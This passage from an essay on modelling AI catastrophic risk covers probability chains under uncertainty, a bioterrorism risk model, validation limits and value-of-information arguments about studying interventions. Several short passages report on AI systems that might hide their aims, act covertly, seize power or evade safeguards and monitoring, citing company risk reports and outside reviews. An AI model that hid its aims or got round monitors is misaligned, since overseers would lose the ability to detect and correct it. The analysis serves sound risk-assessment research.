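*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows that a chain of probabilities can easily mislead once modellers add uncertainty to it. The funder Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own six probabilities. The median total was about 9%, but reviewers differed very widely. The model gives no total for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. A shared model can show where two people disagree only if both accept its steps.

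The modellers then replaced each of Carlsmith's probabilities with a range. As they widened the ranges, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer, had found the same effect and concluded that the risk was lower than people thought. But the mean hardly moved, which makes sense because knowing less about AI shouldn't make the world safer.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. An evaluator first gives each step a probability of 50%, then decides that 10%, 50% and 90% are equally plausible for each.

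| | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps have a probability of exactly 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Each step is at 10%, 50% or 90%, independently of the other | 9% | 25% |
| Each step is at 10%, 50% or 90%, but both are always at the same value | 25% | 36% |

The second row has nine equally likely combinations, with risks of 1%, 5%, 5%, 9%, 9%, 25%, 45%, 45% and 81%. The median is 9% and the mean is 25%. One low probability is enough to make a product small, so most combinations fall below the mean, while the three highest pull it up.

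The mean is the right figure for decisions. If there were 900 worlds, 100 for each combination, the catastrophe would happen in 225 of them, or 25%, and three-quarters of those would be in the three most dangerous combinations. A measure that halved the probability of one step would prevent about 112 catastrophes. An evaluator who used the median would expect it to prevent only about 40, and might wrongly decide that it wasn't worth doing.

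The illusion is reversed when the list is of things that must go right, and adding uncertainty would seem to make the world more dangerous. If people survive only when both steps succeed, with the probabilities in the second row, the median risk is 91% and the mean is 75%.

The median does matter for some questions. The Drake equation multiplies several uncertain factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that allowing for uncertainty in these factors greatly raises the probability that there are none. Their conclusion is sound because they asked how often the product falls below one, which depends on the low end of the distribution.

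The third row of the table points to a more serious problem with the Carlsmith model. For any two uncertain probabilities x and y,

mean of x × y = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y.

The covariance is positive if x tends to be high when y is high. The model sets it to zero, which the modellers say is probably wrong. If the same facts would make AI both hard to control and hard to stop, the mean risk is higher than the model's estimate. An evaluator can't correct this error by estimating each step more carefully.

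### A model of bioterrorism and its reviewers

Righetti's bioterrorism model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* can be compared with other people's judgements of the same risk. It divides the individuals who might cause an epidemic into three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a first degree in science or technology, and 200 million others.

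In the main scenario, AI becomes good at coaching people through laboratory work and at planning attacks. The share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory rises from 20% to 40% in the first group, from 1% to 11% in the second and from 0.1% to 1% in the third. Righetti also assumes that people in the last two groups become twice as likely to try. The estimated risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year.

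Breaking the risk into parts shows how much the estimate depends on that last assumption. At the model's central values, removing it would lower the 1.0% estimate by more than two-fifths.

Breaking the risk into parts did not make Righetti's estimate precise. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the extra help from AI, and 0.15% to 13% with it. Even these ranges may be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside it 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. Experts make the same mistake. Seven well-known engineers each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would fail, and none of the ranges contained it. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was also certain that the study's error ranges were too narrow.

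Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the bioterrorism report and gave their own estimates of the parameters and the overall risk. Their median estimates of the risk were 0.1% without the extra help from AI and 0.6% with it. These are close to Righetti's result, and both sets of figures imply that AI would multiply the risk by six or seven.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's analysis and may have started from its numbers. The earlier survey of direct forecasts, which Righetti co-wrote, is also hard to compare, because it covered every kind of human-caused epidemic and its figures should have been higher. A fair test would give one panel only the model's questions and another only the question about the total, and then compare the results, though this would show only whether the two methods agree. Righetti also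 notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models and came to vastly different conclusions, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee agreement.

Both of the report's main figures apply only if nobody introduces further mitigations. Righetti expects that mitigations could lower the risk significantly, and the model can represent them. DNA screening would increase the share of attackers who are stopped, and safeguards on AI models would reduce the share whom AI can help. A measure that affected all attackers equally would have to stop 85% of them to bring the risk back from 1.0% to 0.15%. In the direct forecasts, safeguards and screening together removed about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI, but the model can't be used to check whether that is realistic.

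### Feedback and organisational causes

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose warning Touzet and colleagues cite against safety cases, has a more basic objection to models that describe an accident as a chain of events. Many accidents happen even though every part of a system works as intended, because the parts interact in a way nobody planned. Others happen because an organisation under pressure to save time or money gradually relaxes its controls. Leveson would instead ask who is supposed to keep the system safe, what information they receive, and why their control might fail.

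Several cases in *Facts vs. Fears* fit this description. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misread the reactor's condition because of poor training and a badly designed control room. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people felt safe and built more on flood plains, so average yearly damage rose. A chain that multiplied flood frequency by a fixed amount of damage per flood would have made the dams and levees look like a success.

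An AI company could have similar problems. Suppose it has three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous cases, so together they miss one in 1,000. A competitor then announces a new system, and managers cut the time for testing. If each safeguard now misses 20%, together they miss eight in 1,000. The risk has risen eightfold from a cause that may not appear in the fault tree.

Modellers can answer part of this by adding "pressure to release" to a Bayesian network, with an arrow to each safeguard. Feedback is harder to represent, because a standard network can't contain a loop. Jackson and colleagues say that modellers could either give each variable a separate value for each period, so that this year's attacks affect next year's defences, or simulate attackers and defenders who respond to each other. EleutherAI's model of control over AI development already consists largely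 of feedback.

These additions need more parameters, and there are even fewer data for them. A modeller could instead keep the chain simple and update it often, but participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against a chain that nobody updates. It doesn't favour direct judgement, though, because an expert who estimates the total risk may also overlook commercial pressure.

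### How far anyone can validate a risk model

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that no such records exist for AI risk models, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Without such records, nobody can show that these models are accurate.

Because cyberattacks already happen, modellers could try backtesting, which means checking a model's predictions against past events, but the data are poor. Estimates of damage differ widely between sources, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. It is also getting harder to make the comparison with a world without AI. As attackers come to use AI routinely, few attacks will show what they could do without it, and researchers may have to recruit volunteers to find out.

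Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Estimating the correlations would be a lot of work, since each pair of parameters needs its own estimate. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. The estimates would also be uncertain, and including them could add more error than it removes. These problems are a good argument for models with few parameters.

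Workshop participants suggested some partial checks. One is a sensitivity analysis, in which modellers vary each parameter to see how much the result changes. If it changes little, an error in that parameter matters less. Another is to see whether the same parameters come out as most important when different experts supply the numbers. A model could pass both checks and still be wrong, for example because it leaves out a route to harm.

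Experiments can test individual parameters. Righetti's definition of a capable AI laboratory coach includes a result from a randomised trial, in which AI would have to enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. Active Site's 2025 trial came close to testing this. The rough 95% range for AI's effect on the share of participants who completed the core tasks was from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, which excludes a rise of 10. The participants and tasks differed somewhat from those Righetti had in mind, but the trial suggests that AI did not yet meet the definition in mid-2025, so the estimate of 1.0% did not yet apply. Testing today's systems would require a new trial.

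Another proposal is to build several models and combine them, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can check predictions against the weather every day, so they give more weight to models that have predicted it well. For AI catastrophes, nobody knows which models deserve more weight. Jackson and colleagues still see a benefit in building several, because a large difference between two models shows which assumptions matter most.

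### Whether errors in the level of risk matter

A model that can't give the right level of risk might still rank interventions correctly. Whether it does depends on the kind of error.

Suppose we use Righetti's figures to compare two hypothetical measures. Measure A prevents half of the additional risk due to AI, and measure B prevents 40% of all the risk, whether or not it is due to AI. A lowers the yearly risk by half of 0.85 percentage points, or about 0.43, and B lowers it by 0.40. If Righetti's risk estimates are all ten times too high, because far fewer people want to cause an epidemic, A is still slightly better. The same is true using the reviewers' lower medians.

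But suppose only the first figure is wrong, and the risk without extra help from AI is 0.3% instead of 0.15%. A then lowers the risk by 0.35 points, and B is better. This error is much smaller than the tenfold one, and well inside Righetti's range, but it changes the relative size of the two parts of the risk. An evaluator who only wants to compare measures should therefore worry more about the balance between routes than about factors that affect every route equally.

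The fault-tree experiment gives some idea of how well people judge that balance when a model is incomplete. Students who saw the full tree thought battery problems were 37% more common than fuel problems. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave higher estimates for both, but still thought battery problems were 40% more common. The balance changed much more with the second pruned tree, where students thought starting problems were only 4% more common than ignition problems, compared with 35% for the full tree.

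Leaving out a route to harm is a bigger problem for comparisons, because a measure that acts only on that route appears to do nothing. A model of AI risk that includes misuse but not takeover will rank any safeguard against misuse above the best method for detecting hidden aims, however accurate its numbers are.

Errors in the level matter much more when a decision depends on the size of an effect. Measure A might justify its cost if it reduces the risk by 0.43 percentage points but not if it reduces it by 0.043. A regulator who enforces a limit needs a cautious upper estimate, but Jackson and colleagues point out that models that leave out routes tend to give a lower one.

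## Whether risk assessment has to come before the study of interventions

Since a model that leaves out a route to harm can rank interventions wrongly, it may seem that researchers should assess the whole risk from AI before anyone studies how to lower it. The argument for that order goes as follows:

1. The effect of an intervention is a change in a risk.
2. People can know how a risk changes only if they have a model of it.
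3. Broad risk assessment, which estimates how large a risk is overall and where it comes from, produces such a model.
4. So broad risk assessment has to come before the study of interventions.

An effect is by definition a change in a risk, but people can know the size of a change without knowing the level it starts from. Adding a two-kilogram book to a suitcase makes it two kilograms heavier, whatever is already inside. The risks from separate, unlikely routes to a catastrophe add up in nearly the same way. In the earlier example, halving a 4% misuse risk lowered the total risk by about two percentage points, even when the evaluator had overlooked a 5% takeover risk.

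Evaluating an intervention does not always require a model of the risk. Semmelweis could judge handwashing by counting deaths, without understanding what caused them. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so an evaluator of AI safeguards needs some idea of how a measure would prevent one, but only for the pathways the measure affects. Judging a DNA screening law, for example, does not require estimating the chance that AI systems will seize power.

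A broad risk assessment also doesn't necessarily produce the causal model needed to evaluate an intervention. Touzet and colleagues describe the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid according to their likelihood and impact. The grid helps a government compare threats, but a pandemic's position on it doesn't show how much a stockpile of vaccines would help. By contrast, Righetti modelled one kind of bioterrorism in enough detail to represent DNA screening, without assessing the rest of the risk from AI.

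Assessors often have to study interventions before they can estimate a risk, so the conclusion is also wrong that the dependence runs in only one direction. Barrett and Baum describe the risk from superintelligence as a race to develop safety measures before superintelligence itself. Estimating that risk requires estimating when the safety measures will be ready, which nobody can do without looking at safety research.

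Today's risk likewise depends on how well today's safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the AI company's latest assessment of its own systems, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) and had not noticed at the time. Because the company had been wrong about this intervention, it had also been wrong about the level of risk, and its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons got worse in retrospect.

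### Decisions that depend on the total

Some decisions do require an estimate of the total risk. A regulator needs one to check whether the risk is below a legal limit, and a government would want one before dividing its budget between AI and pandemics.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that proposals for outside groups to verify AI companies' safety commitments are premature, because the science of measuring the risk that people lose control of AI has barely begun. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the systems to do well on those benchmarks.

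This is a good reason to put assessment first when the intervention is a rule about the level of risk. If a company promises to stop training once the risk passes some limit, nobody can check the promise without measuring the risk. Other interventions don't have to wait for an assessment. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving AI systems. They did this without a settled method for measuring the risk.

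### Starting from the risk or from the options

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, sets out the usual order. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how severe they are, evaluates which ones need action, and then treats them by choosing and carrying out measures. The standard allows going back and forth between these steps, so an organisation can consider treatments before it finishes its analysis. Touzet and colleagues consider the standard less relevant to advanced AI because it is mainly about risks to an organisation, and AI could harm society at large. But their own proposal also puts risk modelling first.

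American environmental regulators have followed a similar order. In 1983 a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, separated risk assessment from risk management, partly to stop policymakers from interfering with the science. Some readers of the report, known as the Red Book, took this to mean that assessors shouldn't know which decisions their work was for. In 1997 a presidential and congressional commission also put risk analysis before the choice of options.

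The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) recommends that the Environmental Protection Agency identify its options before it assesses a risk. When something suggests a danger, officials would list the possible responses, which usually include doing nothing. They would then plan the assessments that could help them choose. Assessors would estimate the risk as things stand and under each option, including any risks that an option would raise. Before deciding, officials would check whether the results were good enough to tell the options apart, and if not, they would go back to planning.

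Adam Finkel, a risk analyst who served on the committee behind the report, calls this approach "solution-focused risk assessment". Analysts using it first evaluate the available solutions, rather than the severity of the problem. It has since spread beyond American regulation, and *Exploring the ‘solution space’ is key* describes its use for chemical pollution in rivers and other surface waters.

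One reason to begin with the options is that assessors then know when to stop. Someone who wants the right figure for a risk can go on refining it for years. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly risk by at least 0.01 percentage points, and experts' estimates of its effect range from 0.05 to 0.5 points. Settling this tenfold disagreement wouldn't change the decision, because even the lowest estimate is above the threshold. The National Research Council warns that assessors with no decision in view may produce detailed analyses of uncertainty that nobody needs.

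Knowing the options also affects how assessors report their uncertainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system poses a 5% risk, and an 80% chance that it poses none. An assessor could report the average, 1%, but one who knew the options could instead report that strict confinement is best if the risk is 5% and no action is best if it is zero. Officials can see from the second report that their choice depends on which theory is right, so finding out which one is right may be worthwhile.

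Starting from the options can also reveal side effects. After American regulators limited workers' exposure to the solvent methylene chloride in 1997, manufacturers began promoting a substitute, 1-bromopropane, which was already known to damage nerves. Officials would have to consider the substitute if they asked what companies would do under each possible rule, but would have no reason to if they studied only the dangers of the first solvent.

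The committee would also ask what purpose a risky product serves and how people could achieve it with the least risk. An AI company that asks only how dangerous its biology system is may consider only whether to release or withhold it. If the company asks how virologists could get the same help more safely, it will also consider offering the system only to laboratories it has vetted.

### Dangers missing from the list of options

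Critics fear that people who choose their options early will overlook dangers that none of the options addresses. Suppose officials list three measures against AI catastrophes, all aimed at misuse: filters on dangerous requests, closing suspicious accounts, and DNA screening. If they assessed only the factors that distinguish these measures, they would compare different kinds of attacker in great detail and might never ask whether AI systems could seize power. They might not notice the gap either, since the students who saw a pruned fault tree mostly failed to notice what was missing.

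The National Research Council accepts that a badly restricted list of options could distort the whole process, but says the traditional order has the same fault less visibly, because officials can ask assessors to evaluate a single measure they have already picked. The Council proposes that the agency invite outside suggestions and answer each in writing, either by evaluating the option or by explaining why another is clearly better. It would still allow assessments done only to find out whether a problem is serious, and says the agency should pay attention to both problems and interventions.

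This reply works better for chemicals than for AI. The committee assumes that some signal of harm has already reached the agency, such as pollution near a factory. An AI system that hides its aims may give no such signal, and outsiders can't suggest remedies for a danger they haven't thought of. Somebody therefore has to look for dangers without a remedy in mind. But others can start work on known dangers before that search is finished, and even a long assessment could miss a danger.

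Another objection is that officials with a favourite option may press assessors to exaggerate its benefits. The committee answers that keeping assessors ignorant of the options doesn't protect them from pressure, because a manager can still, without explaining why, order them to make a risk look smaller. It recommends that independent reviewers examine some of the agency's decisions each year and publish what they find. AI companies need such reviewers even more, since they assess the risk from their own products, choose the safeguards and pay for them.

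The committee also considers whether having more options would lead to endless analysis. It expects little extra work, because a model that can represent one option can usually represent others. This is plausible for two measures on the same pathway, such as DNA screening and controls on laboratory equipment, but less plausible for comparing DNA screening with tools that detect hidden aims in AI systems, because a model of how viruses are made does not help evaluate those tools.

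### What it is worth to know the risk first

Deciding whether to assess a risk before acting on it is partly a matter of calculating the value of information, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if we learn something before making it. Anthony Barrett, who built the ASI-PATH fault tree with Baum, proposed in 2017 using this idea to judge which research on global catastrophic risks is worth doing.

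The earlier example had two independent routes to a catastrophe, one with a probability of 4% and the other 1%. Suppose a funder is only 70% sure that misuse is the larger route and accidents the smaller, and has enough money to halve one of them. The table shows how many percentage points each choice would take off the total risk.

| | If misuse is the larger route (70%) | If accidents are the larger route (30%) | Expected reduction |
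|---|---|---|---|
| Halve misuse now | 1.98 | 0.48 | 1.53 |
| Halve accidents now | 0.48 | 1.98 | 0.93 |
| Find out which is larger, then halve it | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Without further research, the funder should halve misuse, for an expected reduction of 1.53 points. Knowing for certain which route is larger would raise the expected reduction to 1.98 points, a gain of 0.45.

The total risk is 4.96% whichever route is larger, so even a perfect estimate of it wouldn't help the funder choose. An assessment has to compare the routes to be useful for this decision.

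Real assessments can be wrong. If a study identifies the larger route correctly with probability a, whichever route that is, then its value in percentage points is

1.5 × (a − 0.7), or zero if a is below 0.7.

The 1.5 is the difference between halving the risk from the right route and halving the risk from the wrong one. A study that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.15 points, a third of the value of certainty. A study that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the funder could do as well by backing misuse without it. Nobody can check risk models of AI catastrophes against past cases, so a funder may not know whether a study is reliable enough to be worth buying.

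Research also takes time. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over ten years and a perfect study takes one year. If the funder does nothing until the study is finished, the expected reduction falls by a tenth, from 1.98 to about 1.78 points. That is still better than the 1.53 points expected from acting without the study, but if the study took more than about two years and three months, the funder would do better to act without it. For a study that is right 80% of the time, the limit is about 11 months.

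The funder may not have to wait for the study. If money is easy to move from one measure to another, the funder could start on misuse at once and switch to accidents if the study supports doing so. With a perfect one-year study, this gives a reduction of about 1.94 points, more than either waiting for the study or never doing it. So even when knowledge of the risk is valuable, it doesn't always have to come first. The case for waiting is stronger when a measure is hard to reverse, as a law or an international treaty can be.

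The value of the study also depends on the other options. If the same money could pay for a measure that halves the risk from both routes, the total would fall by 2.47 points whichever route is larger, so there would be no reason to find out which one is. Robust decision making looks for measures of this kind. If the measure cut both routes by only 35%, it would lower the risk by 1.73 points, and knowing for certain which route is larger would be worth 0.25 points instead of 0.45. If it cut both by 40%, that knowledge would be worth almost nothing.

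A funder therefore can't tell how useful an assessment is without some idea of what the interventions can do, which is another reason not to complete the assessment first. Barrett and Baum similarly write that the purpose of risk analysis is to inform decisions. They also note that there are often infinitely many possible actions, so an analyst has to pick a few that each represent a class, such as giving up the development of superintelligence or funding safety research.

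The calculation leaves out anything that isn't on the funder's list, and a broad study might find a third route. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it reveals a 5% takeover risk, which the funder could halve for the same money. Moving the money from misuse to takeover would lower the total risk by about half a point more, so this chance adds only 0.05 points to the value of the study. If the discovery brought in enough new money to halve both risks, it would add about 0.24 points. An open-ended search for dangers may therefore be most valuable when it persuades more people to work on them. But the 10% is a guess, and nobody can calculate the probability of finding a danger that no one has imagined.

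### What a low overall risk leaves open

An overall risk rating can reveal little about interventions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, considers, among other dangers, that the company's AI systems might cause a catastrophe because their aims are not what people intended. It separately assesses how capable the systems are of acting covertly, how likely they are to have harmful aims, and whether safeguards would limit the damage, and then gives an overall rating. According to the blog post on the report, this rating rose from "very low" to "low". The change doesn't show whether the systems had become more capable, less well aligned or less well guarded.

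METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the systems' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

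Two invented companies show why the reason matters.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Its AI systems are able to cause a catastrophe | 1% | 50% |
| They try to cause one, if they are able to | 20% | 20% |
| The safeguards fail, if the systems try | 50% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk without the safeguards | 0.2% | 10% |
| Risk once the systems are certainly able to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.2% |

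Both companies could truthfully report a risk of 0.1%. The safeguards lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points at company A and by 9.9 at company B. Someone who knew only the reported figure might conclude that both sets of safeguards work well. If the METR reviewers' explanation is right, Anthropic's position in July 2026 was more like company A's.

The present effect of company A's safeguards is also a poor guide to the value of improving them. At today's level of capability, halving the safeguards' failure rate would lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. Once the company's systems are certainly able to cause a catastrophe, the same improvement would lower the risk from 10% to 5%. The company therefore has good reason to work on safeguards while the risk is low, but a reader who saw only the low rating might think the opposite.

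The review is limited evidence about Anthropic's safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Their view that capabilities mattered most is a judgement, since they did not test what would happen without the safeguards. They did learn something about one intervention, Anthropic's monitoring, because examples missing from the public version led them to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

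Advocates of risk models can also draw support from this case. Considering capabilities, alignment and safeguards separately let the reviewers explain why the risk was low. So a broad assessment helps people judge interventions only if it shows how each factor affects the total risk.

Companies may be less willing to publish the parts of a risk assessment than its overall conclusions. In November 2026 METR published a much more detailed study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

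Knowing that the risk is low isn't enough to decide when to act, either. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July systems was low, but found it plausible that those systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful because some measures take a long time to prepare, and a company that waited for the risk itself to rise might start too late.

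### When the two kinds of research compete

The same research can inform both estimates of a risk and the study of interventions. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, measured both how much AI helps beginners and how much a perfect safeguard could achieve at that step. Modellers who have divided an attack into steps can use the same steps to represent a defence. Tests of safeguards also improve risk estimates, since a company that finds a hole in a filter learns that its systems were more dangerous than it thought.

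They compete when they need the same scarce people. A security expert can't fix software while estimating parameters for a ransomware model. If the effect of a measure is proportional to the money spent on it, the funder in the example above should spend at most about 23% of the budget on finding out which route is larger, even if the answer is certain to be right. For a study that is right 80% of the time, the limit is about 9%.

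Before paying for a broad assessment, a funder could list the available measures and ask which results would change the choice. If no plausible result would, the money is better spent on the measures. But a funder who can't name any promising measures may need a broad assessment to show where to look, or early experiments to find out what is technically possible.

An assessment that is useless to one funder may still be worth paying for, because many people can use the same results. A funder who can halve both routes gains nothing from learning which is larger. But a police force that can act only against misuse might use the answer to decide how many officers to assign, and a regulator might use it to choose which safety rules to write first. A government or large foundation that pays for assessments should add up the value of each one to all these users, because the total could justify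 a study that no single user would pay for.
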